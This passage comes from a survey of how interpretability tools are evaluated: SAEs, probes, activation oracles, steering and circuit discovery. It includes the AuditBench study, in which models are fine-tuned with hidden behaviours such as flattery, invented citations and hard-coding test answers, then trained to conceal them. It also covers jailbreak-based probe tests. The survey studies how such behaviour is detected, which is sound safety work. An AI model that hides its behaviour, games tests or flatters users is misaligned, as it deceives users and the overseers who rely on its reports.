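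A model reading about a car represents the car's brand and colour whether or not the model's rule uses them, so a tool that reports what the activations contain will report these fields either way. Heap and colleagues' random transformers had a similar problem, since SAEs could find structure in them that came from the input.

SAE scores that used gradients didn't depend on which field was involved or on its place in the rule. Zhong and colleagues suggest that SAE latents are a poor way to divide up the gradient. The SAEs may also have had no latent for the rule, because they came from a public collection for the original Gemma 2 and the model learned the rule later. The analysis didn't cover circuit tracing, which may have failed because the investigator couldn't make sense of so much output, even after the researchers filtered it and cut it to about 200,000 tokens.

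Better prompting seems unlikely to change the overall result. Zhong and colleagues had the coding agent Claude Code spend about 25 hours trying to improve the investigator. The agent tested 78 versions, some with SAE features, and improved on relevance patching by only one or two points.

The task suits gradients because the investigator mainly has to find out which fields affect the decision, and gradients estimate this. The test isn't circular, because the researchers chose the rule before they applied any tool. But the task's focus on fields means that Pando can't show whether SAEs would help with other questions, such as which concepts a model uses when its input has no labelled fields.

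### Fourteen hidden behaviours

AuditBench uses behaviours closer to those that safety researchers worry about. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 of them in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, including flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and praising the work of researchers from one company while treating everyone else normally.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. In *transcript distillation*, the model trains on conversations that display the behaviour. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, it trains on 40,000 invented documents that describe the behaviour. Many of the models readily described their behaviour when asked, so they were also trained not to, either on answers that didn't reveal the behaviour or with a method called KTO, which also penalised answers that did. The 14 behaviours and four training combinations make 56 models.

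The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It then submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools didn't look inside the model. They used another language model to write 20 or 100 varied prompts at once:

- Some prompts were plain text for the model to continue, without the usual chat format (58.0%).
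- Some made the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply (53.2%).
- Some fixed the opening words of the model's answer (51.6%).

When the investigator had to write these prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

The best tools that use activations were *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and one form of *steering*, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model writes. In this form, the vector came from answers whose opening words invited a confession. The logit lens and SAEs helped little. Steering towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which misled the investigator.

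The results depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. The activation tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models without KTO, but made almost no difference on transcript-trained models without KTO. On KTO-trained models, these tools did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse on average than chat alone. Continuing plain text worked in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models without KTO, probably because those models had learned the behaviour from plain text. No tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points on transcript-trained models with KTO.

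A poor result may also be due to the investigator. One model wrote code that passed tests by hard-coding the expected answers, and the SAE's active latents included one about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator saw this latent but asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. AuditBench therefore measures how well a particular investigator uses a tool, and the same tool may score higher with a better investigator.

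The answer key can also be incomplete. When Sheshadri and colleagues checked their first set of models, some continued past the end of their answer and invented a reply from the user, which happened in 20.3% of the sampled transcripts. The cause was a mistake in the KTO training data: about 11% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. An investigator who had reported the invented replies would have been marked wrong, even though the models did produce them. The original Llama model may have other odd habits that nobody planted, and finding those wouldn't count as correct either.

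### Traces of narrow training

A tool might also succeed because fine-tuning leaves marks that natural behaviours would not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues tested this on 33 models with planted behaviours in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these average differences into words and used them for steering.

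The differences often revealed the planted behaviour, even though the texts were unrelated to it. One model had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers, and its difference translated into words such as "cat" and "kitty". An investigator with these results and five questions for the models identified the general subject of the training in 91% of cases. The best investigator without the results did so in 39% of cases, although it could ask 50 questions.

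Minder and colleagues think this is a kind of overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time. To test this, they restored the original activations along the direction of the difference in three models. All three became worse at predicting their fine-tuning texts, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. Broad training of the sort that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. So a tool that finds a planted behaviour from such a difference may find nothing in a model that acquired the behaviour through ordinary training.

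They recommend mixing unrelated texts into the training data. Even one unrelated text for every ten about the planted behaviour made the traces much weaker, although in some models it also weakened the behaviour.

### The same behaviour from different training

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found mixing to be a less dependable remedy in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained 61 small models with three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food and mentioning submarines in any military discussion. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models displayed each behaviour about equally often, since a behaviour might otherwise be easier to find simply because the model showed it more.

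In eight comparisons with equal amounts of relevant and unrelated data, the unrelated data made activation oracles substantially less accurate in two cases and more accurate in two, and made little difference in the other four.

The training method greatly affected how easily the tools found a behaviour, even though the behaviour was equally common across methods. But no ranking of the training methods held across all behaviours, tools and base models. Generating new training data alone made the submarine behaviour harder to find. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, so random variation in training probably doesn't explain the differences, but Szablewski and colleagues checked this only for the cake facts.

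In one of the seven methods, which was meant to be more realistic, Szablewski and colleagues altered part of OLMo 2's original training data instead of adding the behaviour to a finished model. The resulting models were often among the hardest to interpret.

*Distillation*, in which a fresh model learns from the answers of one that already has the behaviour, also made the behaviour hard to find. Activation oracles identified it in 16.3% of cases for the distilled models, compared with 41.1% for the models they learned from and others of the same kind. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that this is because the fresh model is trained only on ordinary answers that happen to include the behaviour, and not on the unnatural training texts.

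These models have only about a billion parameters and simple behaviours, so the effects may differ in size in larger models. But the results make it risky to judge a tool by models from a single training method. It is also unclear whether success on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found in *Would This Change Your Answer?* no benefit from the same kinds of tools on behaviours that nobody had planted.

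### Damaged models

Fine-tuning can also harm a model in ways that affect the tools. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 of Pando's car-buying models that had learned only to answer yes or no. Their ordinary conversation scored about 86% as high for quality as the original Gemma's, and another language model could usually distinguish their reasoning on maths problems from the original's.

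They retrained the models on the same rules with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer to another. This restored much of what the models had lost. They then ran nine of Pando's methods on both sets of models. The logit lens tended to improve most at revealing the rule where general knowledge and conversation had recovered most. Changes in model quality explained 25% of the variation in how much the logit lens improved, beyond the effect of tree depth.

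Damaged models may therefore partly explain Pando's poor result for the logit lens. But the correlation doesn't show that the logit lens would beat the ten examples alone on undamaged models, and most of the other tools showed no reliable correlation.

The pattern was also less consistent in a second set of 163 models, which Wang, Bau and Wallace trained to give biased answers to medical questions. Models with better medical knowledge revealed more about a racial bias, while models with better conversational ability revealed less about a gender bias. Although the models had been trained only to choose an answer, without any reasoning, when asked to think step by step they openly used the bias in 79% of cases for race, 44% for gender and 9% for age. Investigators who could only talk to the models did best on the biases that the models mentioned most, which is another example of the elicitation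 confounder.

Wang, Bau and Wallace also found that, in five runs with the same tool on the same depth-three model, Pando's investigator wrote structurally different rules, with accuracies from 47% to 87%. The overall comparisons are more reliable because they average over hundreds of models, but a result for a single model means little without repeated runs.

### Behaviour without a known mechanism

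A planted behaviour is independent ground truth, because researchers choose it before they use any tool and can confirm it by running the model. Pando also tested the investigator only on inputs where the model's decision agreed with its tree. However, researchers know only how the model's outputs depend on its inputs, so of the three levels of claim, they can check claims about inputs, such as "the decision depends on oversight and risk but not on logging".

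It doesn't let them check claims about the algorithm. Zhong and colleagues say that they do not claim the models encode their rules as decision trees. Suppose a model says yes only if oversight is low and risk is above 70. It might check oversight first and use risk only if oversight is low, as a tree would. Or it might compute

$$s = \mathbf{1}[\text{oversight is low}] + \mathbf{1}[\text{risk} > 70]$$

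and say yes if $s = 2$. Both procedures give the same decision on every possible input, so Pando's answer key can't distinguish a correct account of the procedure from an incorrect one.

Researchers also can't use these models to check claims about components, because ordinary fine-tuning, unlike InterpBench's training, rewards only the outputs and doesn't specify where in the network each step happens.

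One of the AuditBench models expresses scepticism about proposals to regulate AI. The investigator identified this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with an SAE. With the SAE, the investigator saw latents related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led it to ask about AI policy. Those latents may have helped to produce the scepticism, or they may only have responded to the topic. They would have been equally useful as a hint in either case, and the investigator would have received the same score, so even a clear success does not show which explanation is correct.

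## Predicting behaviour and helping with practical tasks

An investigator can sometimes find a planted behaviour from traces of fine-tuning that a natural behaviour would not leave. Researchers avoid that problem by studying what ordinary models already do. They then don't know a behaviour's cause in advance, but they can still test an explanation by its predictions. Someone who claims that the X-ray classifier relies on the metal letter should be able to predict how its output will change when a technician swaps the letter for another. In 2023, Yanda Chen and colleagues proposed a standard called *counterfactual simulatability*, the degree to which an explanation helps an observer predict what a model will do on altered inputs.

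### Edits to ordinary prompts

Karvonen and colleagues used this standard to test interpretability tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps:

1. Draw 30 responses from a model to each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Have a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. Opus also writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single response.
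3. Let Opus test possible causes by editing the prompt, roughly 10 to 15 times. After each edit, the model gives 30 new responses, and another language model answers the fixed question about each one.
4. Have Opus judge, in separate runs, how well the experiments support the explanation.

One behaviour they found is a mistake by Gemma 3 27B. A user asked it to explain a script with a function called `randomNum`, which takes two numbers named `max` and `min`. If $r$ is a random number from 0 up to but not including 1, the function returns

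$$\lfloor \text{max} \times r \rfloor + \text{min}.$$

`randomNum(10, 2)` adds 2 to a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When Opus renamed the parameters to `a` and `b` and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. The names `upper` and `lower` also triggered it, while `multiplier` and `offset` suppressed it. Opus concluded that Gemma had relied too heavily on the names.

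To turn such experiments into test questions, Karvonen and colleagues state each edit as a claim that it changes the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They label the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they drop everything in between. Renaming the parameters moved the rate from 87% to 3%, a change of 83 points, so that claim is true. With 30 responses to each prompt, the standard error of the difference between two rates is at most

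$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.13,$$

or 13 points. Chance would hardly ever produce a change of 50 points if the edit had no effect. The false claims come from edits that Opus had thought worth testing, so a predictor can't dismiss them as absurd.

The predictor, a newer model called Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also query one tool up to five times. The tools were an activation oracle, an SAE with a description of each latent, and a *natural-language autoencoder*, which writes a free-text description of an activation. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with two other predictors. The table gives the AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

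| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and when Opus could make more calls or read more tokens. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 try overnight to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

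The tools did influence the predictor. The natural-language autoencoder led Opus to reverse its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly to "this edit will have no effect". Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

In an example from an earlier run, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video platform, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing the default stopped the behaviour. When Opus saw only the transcript, it leaned slightly towards the right answer, that the default mattered. When it also saw the autoencoder's descriptions, which mentioned famous streamers, it decided that the default didn't matter, because xqc is a famous streamer.

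The tools usually described both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but they rarely connected the two. Another language model found an explicit statement of the cause in the autoencoder's output for only three of 479 true claims. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction improved its AUROC by just 0.001. In a model with a planted behaviour, an investigator can look for a concept unrelated to the conversation, but here the cause was in the prompt, which the predictor could already read.

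Karvonen and colleagues let the tools read activations but not change them, because a predictor that could edit the prompt would run the experiment instead of predicting its outcome, and one that could change activations could approximate the experiment. Their results therefore don't cover ablation, interchange interventions or steering. They also don't show how well the best possible tool could do, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edited prompt.

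### Measured behaviour and unknown mechanism

The labels in this test are independent ground truth about the network. Karvonen and colleagues obtained them without using any of the tools, by running the model on both versions of a prompt and counting how many responses showed the behaviour. They don't treat Opus's written explanations as correct answers, because those may be partly wrong or leave out important causes. The counting still involves some judgement, since a language model decides whether each response shows the behaviour, but it applies the same question before and after the edit.

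As with planted behaviours, the labels cover only inputs and outputs. Renaming the parameters removes Gemma's mistake, but several mechanisms inside the network could explain this. An attention head might carry the word `max` forward to the place where Gemma outputs the upper limit. Or Gemma might have memorised what functions with such parameters usually return, and not work out what this one returns. Either mechanism would produce the mistake with `max` and `min` but not with `a` and `b`. Karvonen and colleagues therefore define an explanation as a claim about behaviour, not about internal computation.

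Another of their experiments confirms that accurate prediction doesn't require access to the mechanism. They trained Qwen3-8B on nearly 24,000 claims about its own behaviour, and trained a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same claims about Qwen. On new claims, Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. They got the same result with the roles reversed. Each model had learned regularities in the other's behaviour from examples, which was enough to do well on the test.

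Some explanations found with the tools can also be guessed without them, which weakens the possible defence that the tools are mainly useful for suggesting explanations nobody would otherwise consider. Karvonen and colleagues checked four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had helped to explain a strange behaviour, such as a model answering an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause. In every case, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. However, there were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers.

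### Detecting harmful requests

Researchers might also test an interpretability tool by checking whether it helps with a task that people want done anyway. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this with SAEs in 2025. They wanted a task that could be defined without mentioning interpretability, and chose detecting harmful user requests.

They trained probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B for about 4,000 prompts, some harmful and some harmless. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with *jailbreaks* (wordings meant to get around a model's refusals) that had not appeared in training. They also made harmless requests look harmful, for instance by asking the model only to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

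They expected SAEs to do well on these unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe can use every dimension of an activation, including any that happen to correlate with harmful prompts in the training data. A probe limited to a few latents should be less likely to rely on such chance correlations, provided that the latents match the concepts the model uses.

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe on a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. With about 20 latents, the SAE probes did nearly perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

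Part of the trouble was that the SAEs lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on an SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, the probe's AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Testing only on familiar prompts would have hidden most of this loss.

SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in an early version of the training data. A latent for question marks separated the two classes so well that the researchers noticed only the harmless prompts contained questions. They fixed the data before comparing the probes, so the linear probe also benefited from the discovery. But the discovery was about the data, and Smith and colleagues point out that one could make it with an SAE trained on a different model from the one being probed.

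### Probes on 113 datasets

Any single task might suit SAEs badly, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They also made the tasks harder in four ways: too few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test examples that differ from the training ones.

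Kantamneni and colleagues simulate a practitioner choosing among several methods. The practitioner tries five standard classifiers, including logistic regression and a small neural network, on validation data and measures the best one on test data. The researchers then add SAE probes to the choices and check whether the test result improves. They call this the "quiver of arrows". It prevents a common error, in which researchers train many SAE probes, pick the one that happens to do best on the test data and compare it with a single baseline.

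Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes would help a practitioner who chose between probes using validation data. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAEs gave no meaningful improvement when data were scarce or class sizes were unequal. With wrong labels or altered test examples, validation data would mislead the practitioner, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did worse on average.

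Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAEs, and Kantamneni and colleagues investigated why. The earlier probes used each latent's highest value over the whole text, whereas their own used only the last token. On 60 of the tasks, SAE probes that used the whole text beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% for SAE probes that used only the last token. When the baselines could also use the whole text, through a simple attention mechanism that learns which tokens matter, the share of wins for SAEs dropped to 8.7%. Much of the apparent advantage had come from giving the SAE probes more of the text than the baselines.

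### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

A direction that detects a concept might also control it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Its 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, came from published descriptions of SAE latents. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote texts that include it.

One of the simplest methods they tested, the *difference in means*, averages the activations for texts with the concept and subtracts the average for texts without it:

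$$w = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{concept present}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{concept absent}].$$

To detect the concept, one measures how far an activation points along $w$. To steer, one adds a multiple of $w$ to the activations. A language model then rates each response from 0 to 2 for how well it includes the concept ($c$), follows the instruction ($i$) and reads as fluent text ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

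$$s = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}.$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, while a 0 on any of the three gives 0. This prevents a method from scoring well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly.

The table shows averages over two layers in each model. ReFT-r1 is a new method that learns one direction for both tasks. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute.

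| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Prompting was the best way to steer, and SAEs did poorly at both detection and steering. The descriptions used to choose latents were partly responsible. When Wu and colleagues chose the latent using labelled texts instead, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the SAE often had a suitable latent that could not be found from its description. Steering did not improve. The gap between detection and steering was even clearer for the linear probe, which was almost the best detector and one of the worst ways to steer.

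In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that better labels would also make steering work. They ran posts from Stack Exchange forums through Gemma 2 9B and matched each latent with the tags users gave the posts, such as "baseball". They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent. Their SAEs scored close to LoRA, but prompting still scored higher.

However, Jørgensen and Hansen's comparison is more favourable to SAEs than the original. They removed latents that scored poorly on a measure of predicted steering ability, then kept the 50 best matches between the remaining latents and concepts. AxBench starts with a concept and requires a direction for it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen started with latents that were likely to work and looked for concepts that matched them. Their result shows that some latents steer well, but a user who wants a particular concept may still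 find no good latent for it.

They also suggest that successful steering could confirm a latent's true label. Successful steering does show that the latent can push the output towards a concept. But they hold the latent at a fixed high value on every token, which ordinary text may never do, and a forced change can act through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, as with Makelov and colleagues' dormant direction in GPT-2.

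### Useful tools and correct explanations

In most of these tasks, the labels record facts about the world, such as which headlines a newspaper's editors put on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. A probe that predicts such labels may rely on information that the model never uses. In the X-ray example, a hospital might train a probe to detect signs of pneumonia from the classifier's middle layers. The probe could be accurate and save lives while the classifier still relied on the metal letter.

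In AxBench, word counts detected concepts without any access to Gemma, with an AUROC of 0.914, within 0.03 of the best method. Wu and colleagues explain that word counts can exploit statistical quirks of text written by a language model. The prompting baseline for detection didn't use Gemma's internals either, because it asked another language model whether the concept was present.

A task can also penalise a correct description. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all. The latent failed as a detector of living rooms, but "active on the English phrase *living room*" may still be an accurate description of what it responds to. If so, the SAE described the model's activations correctly.

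Steering scores come closer to measuring the network itself, because they are based on what the model writes after an intervention. But a method can score well without explaining the network. Prompting scored highest by a wide margin, even though a prompt that tells a model to mention baseball doesn't show how the model represents baseball.

### The argument over proxy tasks

Researchers who favour practical tasks know that such tasks don't test whether an explanation is true. Smith and colleagues doubt that models contain a crisp set of true concepts, and think imperfect understanding could be enough for important aims, such as detecting whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' goals. They argue that if SAEs will one day help with this, they should already make some smaller task easier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda and others at Google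 DeepMind extended this argument to interpretability in general, proposing that researchers measure progress on *proxy tasks*, which stand in for the problems they care about.

Karvonen and colleagues also justify stand-ins on the grounds that people most need interpretability tools when no other method can check the answer. Anthropic, for example, has used such tools to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't mention it, and researchers have no known answers to compare the results with. The best substitute may be a task with questions of the same form whose answers researchers can measure.

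A proxy can stop tracking what it is meant to measure, and this may have happened with SAEs. Researchers spent years improving how well SAEs reconstruct activations with few latents, but the improved designs did not give significantly better probes in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests. Benchmarks of usefulness can have the same problem. Chanin found that one SAEBench score was lower for a perfect SAE than for some trained ones. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that probing is also a proxy, although they consider it a better one than reconstruction. Their remedy is to choose tasks that are hard to fake and to put as much effort into the baselines as into the new method.

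Critics can also object that these were the wrong tasks. A linear probe needs labelled examples of a concept, so someone must already have thought of it. The main attraction of an SAE is that it might reveal a concept nobody was looking for, which is no advantage in a test that supplies the labels. Jørgensen and Hansen make a similar complaint about prompting, which may seem an unfair baseline because developers train language models to follow instructions.

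Smith and colleagues partly concede the first objection. After seeing their results, they were no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the concepts Gemma uses, so an SAE could describe Gemma correctly and still do worse than the probe. Or Gemma may have the right concepts and the SAE may have missed them, which would produce the same scores.

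Smith and colleagues argue that the failures have to be considered together. Any single task might suit SAEs badly, but a large advance in interpretability should have produced some clear successes by now, and they found few. SAEs did beat baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, but Smith and colleagues regard the better-documented successes as mostly niche. They decided to give SAE research lower priority but keep using SAEs to explore strange behaviour and faulty data.

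This answer is convincing about how to spend research time, but it has less bearing on whether SAE latents describe a network correctly, because several explanations of what went wrong fit the results. The objection about labels is also somewhat weaker for the CHIVE experiments, where the tools gave no advantage even though nobody gave them a concept to detect.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that an explanation must be falsifiable, be reproducible, and predict failures before anyone observes them. Their example is a translation model trained on texts in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One of its neurons makes the model choose masculine words. On such texts, "this neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" make identical predictions, and an edit to the neuron would work equally well whichever was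 true. Only the first would mean that the model infers a person's gender from their job. Telling them apart requires sentences about female doctors or about men with other jobs. A proxy task can supply this kind of evidence if its designers choose examples for which the rival explanations make different predictions.

### Circuits put to work

Circuits are scored for faithfulness, and a circuit that scores well may or may not be more useful. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, software that finds circuits with many algorithms, scores them and uses them to modify the model.

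Seth and colleagues began with the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and scored each circuit twice, first replacing activations outside the circuit with those from a contrast input, then replacing them with zeros. A circuit from EAP-GP, a variant of the gradient method EAP, scored 1.00 with the contrast input and 0.22 with zeros. A circuit from CD-T, a method that tracks how much each component contributes to the answer, scored 0.89 and 1.00. Yet none of CD-T's top 15 components was among the 15 attention heads they took from the published circuit. Twelve of CD-T's components were MLPs, which the published circuit leaves out.

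The practical test was pruning, which makes a model smaller by removing parts of it. Seth and colleagues used each algorithm's importance scores to remove 30% of the attention heads and MLPs in a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters. They then measured how much accuracy the model kept on BoolQ, yes-or-no questions that the full model answers correctly 75.5% of the time. For comparison, they pruned with standard methods that don't look for circuits. One of these, Taylor, uses gradients to estimate how much the model's loss would rise if a part were removed.

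| Basis for pruning | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Taylor | 102.7% |
| IBCircuit | 98.6% |
| EAP-GP | 92.7% |
| EAP | 86.6% |
| EAP-IG | 57.1% |
| Random choice | 51.9% |
| CD-T | 50.2% |
| Size of the weights | 50.1% |

A model that keeps 50% of its accuracy answers about 38% of the questions correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. Some circuits were therefore very useful for deciding what to prune, and others were useless. Across ten ways of choosing what to prune, the faithfulness score with contrast inputs had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the accuracy kept, so choices with higher faithfulness scores tended to keep less accuracy.

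This figure comes from one model, one task and one random seed, and Seth and colleagues report that the relationship changes sign on other tasks. The result rules out using this score as a reliable forecast, but it doesn't show that faithful circuits are bad for pruning in general. Part of the explanation may be that a contrast input still supplies the information it shares with the original, such as the fact that the text is a yes-or-no question, while pruning removes the parts of the model that carried this information.

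Results differed for other uses, such as *quantisation*, which saves memory by storing weights less precisely. Seth and colleagues used the importance scores to decide which components to keep at higher precision. The score with contrast inputs did not significantly predict how much accuracy the model kept (a correlation of 0.23), but the score with zeros did (0.73). Seth and colleagues suggest that setting a component to zero does similar damage to rounding its weights. The positive result needs repeating, because it rests on only nine methods and is one of several correlations they could have chosen.

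They also fine-tuned the Llama model on BoolQ while updating only the 30% of components with the highest importance scores. Over 16 combinations of method and model, this did no better on average than updating a random 30%. Both approaches left the model's general language ability closer to the original than full fine-tuning did, so this benefit came from freezing most of the weights.

A test on refusals shows why the difference between scores matters in practice. Seth and colleagues looked for the circuit that a small Qwen model uses to refuse harmful requests. When they replaced all activations outside the circuit with activations from harmless requests, the circuit preserved 85% of the difference between the model's responses to harmful and harmless requests. When they used zeros instead, the circuit leaned towards complying with harmful requests, more strongly than the full model did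 with harmless ones. An engineer who had seen only the 85% score might have stripped the model down to this circuit and expected it to keep refusing.

These results don't refute the circuits as explanations. Any ranking that keeps what the model needs does well at pruning, whatever the ranking is based on. The best ranking came from Taylor, which is not an account of how the model answers a question.
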